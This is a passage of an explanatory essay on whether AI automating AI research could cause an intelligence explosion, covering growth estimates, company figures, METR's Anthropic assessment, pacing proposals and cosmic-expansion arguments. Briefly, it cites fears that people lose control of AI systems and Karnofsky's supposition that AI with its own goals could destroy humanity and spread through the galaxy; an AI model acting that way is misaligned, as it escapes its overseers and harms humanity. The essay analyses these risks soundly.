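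His fourth reason, physical constraints, applies most strongly to the chip loops. Chips with more transistors need more energy and can overheat, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across. An explosion driven by software could run on existing chips and would meet these limits later. Thorstad suggests that algorithms might also be near their best possible performance. Software has recently become several times more efficient each year, which would be surprising if little room for improvement remained, though we can't infer from this how much remains.

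Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the quantities engineers improve. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power had produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. The shape of such a curve depends partly on the scale used to measure performance, as with the Elo rating in chess. But the objection adds to the doubts about treating a doubling of training efficiency as a doubling of the number of researchers.

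The objection does not apply to lower running costs, which allow more copies to run however intelligence is measured. But an explosion that depended on extra copies would run into the limits on parallel work and on computation for experiments. Thorstad's objections are therefore stronger together than separately, though they still don't show that growth would stop before it had dramatic effects.

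### Naam's estimate of the loop

Thorstad wrote before AI did much AI research. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) makes a more quantitative case. Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve itself and expects it to advance faster than almost any other technology. But he estimates from current data that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

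One can measure the loop as Yudkowsky measured nuclear fission, by how much further improvement each improvement causes. The loop sustains itself when that number is 1, so Naam's estimate would put it between 0.1 and 0.2. An initial gain of 10% would then lead to another 1% to 2%, followed by ever smaller gains. Together, these later gains would add only 11% to 25% of the original gain. AI would speed up progress, but progress would still depend on continuing input from outside the loop.

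Smith summarises Naam's supporting arguments. Data from OpenAI show AI automating only short pieces of the research process. Returns are diminishing, so each gain in capability should speed up research less than the last. Keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computation. When Naam wrote, he saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating.

Naam adds that companies may need better AI just to maintain the present pace. By Genewein and colleagues' estimates, effective compute grows a little over elevenfold a year, but it would grow only 4.5-fold if spending on hardware stopped growing. To make up the difference, software would have to improve about 7.5-fold a year instead of threefold, which is nearly twice its present rate on a logarithmic scale. AI could therefore almost double the speed of software research without making effective compute grow any faster than it does now.

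Later evidence has weakened the claim that progress was not accelerating. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of Anthropic after three months inside the company. METR found that progress there had accelerated in late 2025, ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree with Naam that an explosion is unlikely, but they also find that progress has sped up. According to Smith, they put more weight on the rising cost of progress, and conclude from a model of the loop that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

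An acceleration is consistent with Naam's main estimate, because even a loop with a strength of 0.2 produces some acceleration while it is strengthening, then settles at a faster steady pace. Whether the strength he measured will last matters more. Chan and colleagues agree that the productivity gains from automation have not reached the threshold for an explosion, but they think newer systems are probably approaching it. Their view is hard to reconcile with a shortfall of 5 to 10 times unless the loop is strengthening very quickly.

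Patel argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI will soon improve at AI research as abruptly as it did at mathematics. Both fields reward persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring areas, and both produce results a computer can check. He expects AI to match the best human researchers within a couple of years, and perhaps within months. In a later reply to critics, he predicts that a single year would then bring as much progress as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6.

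The comparison with mathematics is a good answer to the argument that AI can automate only short pieces of research, since systems limited to short pieces now may soon manage longer ones. It is less convincing as an answer to the argument about diminishing returns. A mathematician can check a proof without a large cluster of chips, but an AI researcher may need one to find out whether an idea works at full scale. Even if AI became as good at machine learning as it is at mathematics, it could still spend much of its time waiting for experimental results.

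Naam says that he could well be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and that the subject needs better data. AI companies hold most of the relevant records, including records of how they divide computation between experiments and running AI systems that do research. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report such figures.

| Friction | What would make it decisive | What is known |
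|---|---|---|
| Computation for experiments | Researchers must test ideas near full scale, and can't learn to extrapolate much further from small tests | Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ are 2.58 and about zero, depending on how they count experiments |
| Tasks that resist automation | People keep a large share of the work, or that share shrinks slowly | Fast enough automation could overcome this in theory, but there are no good data on which tasks will remain |
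| Limits to parallel work | Most important discoveries need long chains of experiments, each dependent on the last | Three laboratories in *AgentRxiv* did little better than one, in a small test with early 2025 systems |
| Data and feedback | AI research needs feedback that computers can't provide quickly | Automatic checking works very well in mathematics and code, while biology is slower and noisier |
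| Long training runs | Runs stay near three months and each one brings only a modest gain | Better tuning and more efficient training can shorten the wait, by an unknown amount |

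## How much of AI research AI now does

During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published some of their own figures on how much AI contributes to their research. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. That figure includes any code that passed review, from new training methods to minor tools. Chan and colleagues report that in March 2026 AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with people supervising only at a high level, and that by August the share had reached 26%. This is a closer measure of research itself because it covers more of the job than code, and it implies that people were still closely involved in about three-quarters of the work.

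OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar change. The company had aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September, meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It considers that goal met, and wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Before June, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that work through a task by themselves) ran for less time in total than its researchers worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. This counts running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach adds a full day to the agents' total.

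OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by stage of research. In January the largest category was code. By August the agents were producing more in every category, including technical help and the monitoring of experiments, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the output. People had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

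### Longer tasks

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a system completes about half the time, tracks what AI can do alone. According to Chan and colleagues, it first doubled about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three. That raises its yearly growth from a factor of about 3.3 to about 16. If the faster trend continues, by mid-2028 AI systems will complete tasks that take an expert several months, long enough to cover many AI research projects.

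Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that the model Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. METR had already added tasks in January, in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

A horizon also depends on how reliable the system has to be. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the best model at the time could complete tasks of about 70 minutes with 80% reliability. If a system fails half the time, a researcher who has to check every result gains less from it than its horizon suggests.

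### Why none of this measures acceleration

When AI makes code quick to produce, people ask for code they would not have bothered to write before. Suppose a team writes 100 lines a day, and AI adds 400 lines of small tools and charts. AI now writes 80% of the code, but the team still writes its 100 lines, and its research may be only slightly faster. For this reason, a blog post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers whose AI wrote 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive as they would be without AI.

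The volume of code has the same weakness. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to this figure and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. But he assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, which some of his colleagues dispute.

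Self-reports of how much AI helps are also uncertain. In a METR survey published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had increased only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects this is because they remembered earlier studies in which people's perceived and measured productivity differed.

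A controlled trial would avoid that problem, but METR has had trouble running one. It pays software developers $50 an hour to do tasks they choose, but they must do half of them without AI, and many no longer want to. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for that reason, so the trial tends to miss the tasks on which AI helps most.

Benchmarks give clearer scores, but success on them doesn't always carry over to real projects. Chan and colleagues cite a March 2026 study that found many AI-written changes that pass a popular programming benchmark would not be accepted into the software they were meant to fix. In November, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. None of them, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, met its standard for employees.

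Even accurate figures for all these activities would not show how much each contributes to a better model. The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company also had more chips by then. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind the measures it reports.

### Twice the old pace at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic came closer to measuring acceleration, because it was about how fast the models were improving. Over eleven weeks, a small team examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

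The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score has grown about 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowers the 1.9 estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for that gap: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than others.

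METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR considered most informative. The company wanted to protect information that could help competitors. METR's judgement that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration therefore rests on evidence that outsiders can't check.

Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began growing almost twice as fast in April 2024, before AI did much AI research. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so it already includes nearly all of this faster period, and the acceleration at Anthropic was in addition to this earlier speedup.

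Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR, but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The calculation has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more training computation. If computation grows no faster than before, software must improve more than twice as fast to double the total. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3 times, then widens this to 2 to 3 because AI may not have caused all of the acceleration.
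2. Software progress depends on labour and on computation for experiments. If the two have equal weight and σ is 1, research effort grows as the square root of labour. Labour must then be 4 to 9 times as productive.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough guess is a tenfold speed-up.

Anthropic's staff informally report a productivity gain of about twelvefold, but how much this speeds up progress is very uncertain. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take a roughly fortyfold productivity gain, about ten times what it saw at the time. The post's own guess was that a fivefold speed-up would be enough.

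If AI caused most of the acceleration, that is some evidence against the strictest views of how much computation limits research. With a σ of 0.5 and equal weights, extra labour alone could at most double research effort, so it could hardly make software improve 2.5 times as fast.

### Self-sustaining acceleration

An acceleration that depends on adding ever more chips and staff could end when the money runs out. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues therefore define a stricter condition, which Chan and colleagues quote. Acceleration is self-sustaining when AI systems can speed up progress "without any growth in exogenous inputs", such as human labour and training computation.

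If Anthropic stopped adding staff and chips, overall progress would probably slow at first, because growth in computation accounts for about half of it. The acceleration would be self-sustaining if software progress then kept getting faster on the existing chips. METR's assessment doesn't establish that it would, because computation was still growing, and AI systems may have needed that growth to achieve what they did.

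Chan and colleagues, drawing on Cunningham and colleagues' analysis, think AI is probably approaching the threshold but has not reached it. Crossing it would be necessary but not sufficient for a software-driven explosion. For example, software that improved threefold one year and 3.1-fold the next, with no new inputs, would meet the definition of the threshold without compressing years of progress into months.

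METR's figures allow a rough estimate of how far there is to go. In a loop where each improvement causes k further improvements, and k is below 1, progress settles at 1/(1 − k) times the pace it would have without the loop. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI made it 1.8 times as fast, so k is about 0.44. If progress was only 1.4 times as fast overall, the lower estimate, the same 80% share gives a k of about 0.24. Both values are above Naam's range of 0.1 to 0.2 but well below 1. The calculation assumes the pace has settled, so k could be higher if AI's latest gains have yet to show up in new models.

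Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. That is faster than Chan and colleagues' example, in which progress becomes ten times as fast as today after 17 months. A single doubling of the pace is weak evidence for either scenario, because a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself could also have produced it.

### What AI researchers think

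For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were academics. The others worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate AI research, what could prevent or slow this, and how people should respond.

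Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then takes over more of the research. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, though 16 interviews included technical reasons to doubt explosive growth.

Company researchers mostly thought the path to automated research was clear, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Fifteen people distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. One doctoral student argued that nobody can reliably recognise a revolutionary idea in advance, which would leave an AI system with little to learn from. OpenAI's finding that agents do very little high-level planning fits this view,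 although it may also reflect what researchers choose to delegate.

Company researchers and academics explained their disagreement differently. Company researchers said they had watched AI overcome one supposed obstacle after another. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, where talking about an intelligence explosion can make a person look like a crank. Sceptics added that companies have investors to impress, and some company researchers acknowledged that people who believe in an intelligence explosion are more likely to join these companies.

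We can't infer from this study what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, and those who accepted may have had unusually strong views. Ten of the 25 were found through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews are also more than a year old. One participant suggested watching for a 40-hour time horizon and thought reaching it might take another five doublings. At least three had happened by June 2026.

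### The warning and its critics

In September 2026, some of the people who might cause an intelligence explosion officially raised concerns about the possibility. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also urged the industry to slow down (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

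Pachocki also signed the warning by Chan and colleagues that month, as did Jack Clark of Anthropic and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They argue that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and that governments should prepare now because an intelligence explosion would move too fast for ordinary policymaking. They fear that AI would gain dangerous abilities before defences were ready, that people would lose control of the systems, and that a state or company could use a modest lead to gain overwhelming power.

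Because of those fears, Chan and colleagues propose that governments get better information about automation inside companies, develop ways to pace or pause it, and plan for emergencies. They argue that the possibility of an explosion is serious enough to justify preparing for it, but they do not say that it is more likely than not.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect AI to improve quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they don't assume that it will end in superintelligence. They think how fast AI affects the world will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's abilities. A hospital, for example, might need years to reorganise its work around a system that took months to build. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient.

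The two positions are partly compatible. Chan and colleagues accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. An explosion of AI progress could therefore happen inside a few companies while most organisations changed slowly. That slowness would offer little protection if the main danger came from the companies' own systems or from a cyberattack, since neither depends on other organisations adopting AI.

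Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. METR's strongest public evidence concerns checkable tasks. AI research involves both, so the speed of the feedback loop in which AI improves AI depends on how much of choosing good research ideas can also become checkable.

### A six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

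Data from OpenAI suggest that stopping a single activity might have so little effect partly because researchers use the freed chips for other work. In August the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and within a week the number of chips devoted to that class of model fell by 59%. Researchers moved other work onto the freed chips, offsetting about 85% of the decline. OpenAI concludes that discussions about pacing AI should cover how computation is allocated.

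Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. This affects the loop more directly, because it lengthens every round. The wait would add about 15% to a three-month round, and nearly 50% if AI cut the round to one month.

### Signs that an explosion has begun

There is no agreed test for the start of an intelligence explosion, and Chan and colleagues leave a precise definition to future work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 measures of automation, progress and human oversight. For five of them, the table lists what one would expect to see during a software-driven explosion and the closest figures available.

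| Measure | During an explosion | Recent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Computation needed to reach a fixed score | Falls faster each year, even if the stock of chips barely grows | Falls to about a third each year, by Genewein and colleagues' estimate |
| AI alone compared with people using AI | People add little | People intervened in over half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks |
| Number of human researchers | Could fall without slowing progress | Grew about 2.4-fold a year at leading laboratories, in Tadepalli's data |
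| Use of chips | Shifts towards running AI researchers | OpenAI's agents run for 3.1 days per human workday, but their share of its chips is not public |
| Major research decisions | AI makes most of them | People at OpenAI still set priorities and decide what to scale up |

The first measure, the computation needed to reach a given score, is the most direct because it tracks software progress itself. Suppose that computation halved in eight months, then in six, then in four, while a company's supply of chips stayed flat. That would be strong evidence of self-sustaining acceleration, especially if the number of researchers had not grown either. In practice, companies keep buying chips, so an analyst would have to estimate how much of the improvement came from the added chips.

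The other measures can change for reasons unrelated to automation. A company might cut its research staff because it had run short of money, or let AI make more decisions because managers had become careless. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* therefore recommends reading the measures together. If staff numbers fell, AI agents began choosing the experiments, and efficiency still improved faster than before, a shortage of money would be a poor explanation for all three changes.

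Outsiders might see the signs late. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, ten expected companies with AI systems that could do AI research to keep them for internal use, and only four expected a public release. Withholding models already affects the evidence from Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the scores of its public models alone could look like steady progress with a single jump at Mythos. The sustained acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included.

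## From faster AI to the biggest event in the universe

The growth models and AI companies' figures are about what happens in data centres on one planet. The cosmic importance claim is that an intelligence explosion there would matter more than anything else in 13.8 billion years of cosmic history, or at least in our part of the universe.

Tallinn made the claim in a cartoon about Fred, a programmer who hears a mathematics professor on the news. The professor predicts that people, and then machines, will turn ever more matter and energy into computers, until every free quark is in use and the universe consists of "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. We would therefore be living at the most important moment since the Big Bang, when the intelligence content of the universe goes "from near zero, to 100 percent". The professor adds that this could turn out wonderfully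 for us, or the expanding cloud of computronium could consume us.

Kurzweil similarly expects intelligence to spread from Earth until it saturates the universe's matter and energy, and the universe in effect wakes up. He estimates that such a universe could perform about 10^90 calculations a second.

Muehlhauser tells the story differently in *Intelligence Explosion*, another chapter of *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*. A spirit watches the universe evolve and is bored for nine billion years, because nothing in it aims at anything. Then a molecule copies itself. Copying errors produce better replicators, which lead to brains and eventually to people who farm, write and build computers. A programmer can make an innovation in a day that evolution could not have found in billions of years, and minds that rewrote their own workings would add a feedback loop that did not exist before. On this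 account, the explosion ranks with the first replicator and the first human minds as a new way for complicated things to come about, and it could deserve that rank even if the machines never left Earth.

Tallinn's and Kurzweil's versions need four more premises:

- The civilisation that comes out of the explosion, whether of people or machines, can spread through space.
- It does spread.
- What it settles early on persists.
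- No other civilisation has already done the same in our region, or will do so before ours gets there.

### Reaching other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that a civilisation able to travel between stars could also travel between galaxies. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and to automate any task they can perform. Their plan has four stages:

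1. Machines take the planet Mercury apart and turn it into mirrors that orbit the Sun. Power from the first mirrors speeds up the mining, so the whole job takes about 31 years.
2. Launchers that run on this power fire probes straight at every reachable galaxy. A more distant galaxy takes longer to reach but hardly any more energy.
3. Each probe slows down with a rocket and delivers a replicator, a machine that builds copies of itself from the material of an asteroid. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest a mass of 30 grams, noting that an acorn weighing one gram can build an oak.
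4. The replicator repeats the process and sends probes to the stars of its new galaxy.

The last two columns of the table give how long the mirrors would have to collect sunlight to power all the launches. The 500-ton replicator comes from a very cautious 1980 design.

| Launch speed | Rocket for slowing down | Galaxies within reach | Sunlight needed, 30-gram replicator | Sunlight needed, 500-ton replicator |
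|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Fission | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| 80% of light speed | Fusion | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| 99% of light speed | Antimatter | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The six hours of the title therefore depend on a very small replicator, though even 11,400 years is short by cosmic standards. Armstrong and Sandberg think the weakest parts of the design are its assumptions about the efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust between galaxies. At 99% of light speed, a probe hitting a speck of about a billionth of a gram would release as much energy as a grenade, so they plan to send 40 probes to each galaxy. If large specks were ten times as common as they assume, it would be difficult to get beyond the Local Group, the 55 galaxies, including ours, that gravity holds together.

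No one has built anything like these machines, but the plan breaks no known law of physics. Armstrong and Sandberg expect the necessary automation within the next few millennia, but it might come much sooner if an intelligence explosion fit centuries of engineering research into a few years.

Still, nobody could reach the whole universe, because space is expanding and distant galaxies are receding too fast for anything we send to catch them. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that we could affect less than 5% of the galaxies we can now see, or about 20 billion. Even at the speed of light, it would take 30 billion years to reach half of them. Tallinn's jump from near zero to 100% would therefore take more than twice the present age of the universe and leave out more than 95% of the galaxies in view. These limits depend on space continuing to expand at an accelerating rate,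 as the standard cosmological model predicts.

Ord's calculations also imply that the speed of AI progress hardly affects how much of the universe a civilisation could reach. The reachable region loses about three galaxies a year, or one part in five billion, so waiting a million years would shrink it by about 0.02%. A civilisation that took ten thousand years to achieve superintelligence could reach almost exactly the same galaxies as one that took a year. The intelligence explosion might still determine who controlled the expansion, or whether anyone survived to begin it.

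### Would anyone go?

Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a civilisation could spread even if nearly all its members preferred to stay at home. If launches require few resources, a religious group, a club of space enthusiasts or a persecuted minority could send probes. A government that wanted to prevent this might have to send its own probes first, to police the galaxies where fugitives could settle. Others might expand to survive local disasters, or to stop rivals from taking the same resources.

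This argument is good for a society with many independent groups. It is less convincing if the explosion leaves one government or one AI system in control of every launcher, because the outcome then depends on what that one party wants. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives several reasons why expansion might never happen in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, including that people who oppose it could block those who want it. He also points out that human extinction would not necessarily prevent expansion. If AI systems with their own goals destroyed us, they could still spread through the galaxy, and the most important event in cosmic history might then be a catastrophe.

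### How long early choices would last

If probes from Earth founded colonies that all changed beyond recognition within a million years, the intelligence explosion would have started the expansion without shaping most of what followed.

A civilisation spread over many galaxies would be hard to destroy, much as a species outlives its individual members. Ord is less sure that its aims would survive. They might change so much that it would be more accurate to say new civilisations had replaced the original.

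Karnofsky describes one way to prevent this. If the settlers were digital people, conscious minds running as software, their designers could program the virtual environment to reset whenever society began to change in a forbidden way, such as a ruling religion losing its influence.

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan might also limit drift, because it puts at most two rounds of colonisation between the original civilisation and its most distant colonies. If each round had a 1% chance of corrupting the founders' aims, about 98% of colonies would keep those aims after two rounds, compared with about 0.004% after a thousand short hops from star to star. But a colony could also change during the billions of years after it was founded.

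Persistence is the premise with the least evidence. Computers can copy instructions almost perfectly, so permanent institutions may be possible. But this doesn't show that anyone would choose them, or that they would survive attempts by clever residents to change them.

*Life, The Universe, and Nothing* concludes that eternal material life is implausible in any universe. But the smallest stars can burn for trillions of years, so even a civilisation that depended on starlight could last hundreds of times as long as the universe has existed so far.

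### Other civilisations

If intelligent life is common, a singularity on Earth might be one of many. The Milky Way has hundreds of billions of stars, so people have often inferred that it must contain other civilisations. The absence of any sign of them is known as the Fermi paradox.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the paradox comes from treating guesses as exact. In their simplified example, the chance of a civilisation arising at a star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2, with an average of 0.1. Multiplying the averages gives one chance in a billion, or about 100 civilisations among 100 billion stars, which makes an empty galaxy look practically impossible. But when each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because a few low draws can make the product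 tiny.

The real uncertainty is much greater, because estimates of how readily life begins could differ by 200 powers of ten. Sandberg and colleagues put the chance that we are alone in the observable universe at 38% before considering the lack of evidence for aliens, and at between 39% and 85% after, depending on which observation they use. The corresponding range for the Milky Way is 53% to 99.6%.

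The highest figures come from the fact that no one seems to have settled our galaxy, which is stronger evidence of rarity if travel is easy. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies. Either almost nobody in those galaxies launched any, or spreading is harder than the plan suggests. This apparent absence is therefore some evidence for the fourth premise and against the first two.

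Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) reach a very different conclusion in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. Life on Earth probably had to go through several extremely unlikely steps to produce us. The chance of completing n such steps on a planet rises as the nth power of the time available. With six steps, a planet habitable for ten times as long has a million times the chance. Most civilisations should therefore arise far in the future, on planets around long-lived stars, which makes us look surprisingly early.

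Hanson and colleagues explain this by supposing that some civilisations expand quickly and take over the space in which later ones would have arisen. When they fit their model to data, such civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume. Each eventually holds between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. We don't see any because they spread at more than half the speed of light, so one that began where we could see it would probably have reached us already.

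In this model, a singularity on Earth could still transform up to 30 million galaxies, but that is only 0.15% of the 20 billion in Ord's reachable region, and many other civilisations would have had a similar beginning. The singularity might therefore be the biggest event in our part of the universe, but it would not be the biggest in the whole universe. However, the model depends heavily on humanity having appeared early. If small, long-lived stars rarely have habitable planets, our early appearance needs much less explanation.

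Someone may also have already settled our region without our noticing. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the empty sky is evidence against civilisations that visibly transform galaxies but does not rule out machines that expand quietly. Armstrong and Sandberg agree that hiding would be only slightly harder than expanding openly. Karnofsky objects that such a civilisation would leave a vast amount of starlight unused, including energy it might need to defend itself.

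### Karnofsky's timeline of the galaxy

Karnofsky says he doubted these arguments for years, probably mainly because it seemed absurd that we would live at such a special time. He now thinks that every alternative is strange too. In his view, AI could set off a productivity explosion this century, and a civilisation could then spread through the galaxy and last for tens of billions of years.

He compares this with a "conservative" view in which the same thing happens 100,000 years from now, after many more civilisations have risen and fallen. The difference is less than one pixel on his timeline of the galaxy. If the history of the universe so far were a line a metre long, 100,000 years would be less than a hundredth of a millimetre. We would still be among the first of a vast number of people, living in the brief period when the galaxy goes from nearly lifeless to largely populated.

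On the "sceptical" view, our descendants never spread through the galaxy. Karnofsky gives the possible reasons for this a combined probability of more than 50%. But he thinks that to be almost certain of it, one would have to know a great deal about the limits of technology, or about what everyone in the future will choose.

The comparison with the conservative view works well because anyone who expects galactic expansion within the next 100,000 years already accepts that we live in an extraordinary period, whatever they think about AI. But the comparison is no reason to think that this century is more important than the next thousand centuries.

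The argument against the sceptics is weaker because it uses "strange" in a different sense. The conservative view is strange because it puts us at a strange point in history, while the sceptical view doesn't do this and is strange only if someone is nearly certain of it. Someone who thought there was an 80% chance that humanity would die out on Earth would have a gloomy view, but not a strange one.

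In *The "most important century" blog post series*, Karnofsky adds an argument from economic growth. The world economy has been growing by a few per cent a year, and he says the galaxy doesn't have enough atoms for this to continue for another 10,000 years. At 2% a year, the economy would be 10^70 times its current size in about 8,100 years. The galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support an economy larger than today's world economy.

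Growth therefore cannot continue at the present rate for much longer than farming has existed, so the last few centuries and the next few are unusual. But growth could end because the economy levels off or collapses, so the argument could hold even if an intelligence explosion never happens.

### Chaisson and Deutsch

In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, the astrophysicist Chaisson (2012) accepts that a technological singularity is probably coming, but sees it as one of many, no more significant than the origin of stars, life, multicellular organisms or language. He measures a system's complexity by how much energy flows through each kilogram of it per second. His figures, in watts per kilogram, are about 0.0002 for the Sun, 2 for a human body, 15 for a human brain, 50 for human society and 8,200 for a modern jet fighter. The most complex systems of each era have had higher values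 than those of earlier eras, and the increase has accelerated. He regards advanced machines as the latest part of this trend.

His measure is useful for comparing very different things, but it is a poor test of Tallinn's claim. A fighter jet scores far higher on it than the pilot's brain, and Chaisson says it does not necessarily measure intelligence. Because it is calculated per gram, it would also be the same for one machine as for enough machines of that kind to fill a billion galaxies. Even if the singularity continues an old trend, the events along that trend need not be equally important.

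In *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch sees no reason to single out AI, since the world already has billions of people. He thinks human minds can in principle understand anything that any mind can. AI could think faster and remember more, but people could add the same hardware to their brains. If he is right, the great change came when minds first became able to create explanations, and AI extends it. Deutsch also thinks progress has no upper limit, in which case there is no 100% for the universe's intelligence to reach.

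But differences in speed and number might be enough to change a galaxy. Machines that thought a million times faster than we do would get through a million years of thinking in a year. They could also survive journeys of millions of years, which Ord thinks would be particularly difficult for humans. So even if Deutsch is right that AI would not be a new kind of mind, it could still carry minds beyond the solar system.

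### What "important" means

People who disagree about whether the singularity would be the most important event ever may be using different standards. One is **physical change**, or how much matter an event rearranges. By this standard the intelligence explosion itself would be negligible, since a single exploding star rearranges far more matter than building data centres would. The expansion into space that followed might be enormous, but the formation of stars and galaxies changed matter everywhere, including in the 95% of visible galaxies that we can never reach. The singularity therefore wouldn't be the biggest event in the whole universe. It probably wouldn't be the biggest in our region either, because surrounding stars with mirrors seems a smaller change than making the stars.

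The claim is stronger if importance means **value at stake**. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom considered our local supercluster of galaxies, which has about ten trillion stars. If each star could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose about 100 trillion potential human lives. Bostrom nevertheless concluded that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total welfare, should accept a delay of more than ten million years to reduce the risk of never settling the stars by one percentage point.

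Numbers this large can make everything in history so far look trivial, but they depend on counting it as a loss when possible people never come into existence, which many moral philosophers reject. The origin of life on Earth also seems to have mattered at least as much as a singularity would, since there would be no singularity here without it.

One way to compare the origin of life with a singularity is by how much each event decides. Suppose a flourishing galaxy is worth 100, an empty one 0 and a galaxy full of suffering −100, and that once life begins, the good and bad outcomes are equally likely. The origin of life then adds nothing to the expected value of the future, because the two outcomes cancel out. On these assumptions, a singularity would be the more important event, but only if it settled which of the two outcomes came about, a difference of 200.

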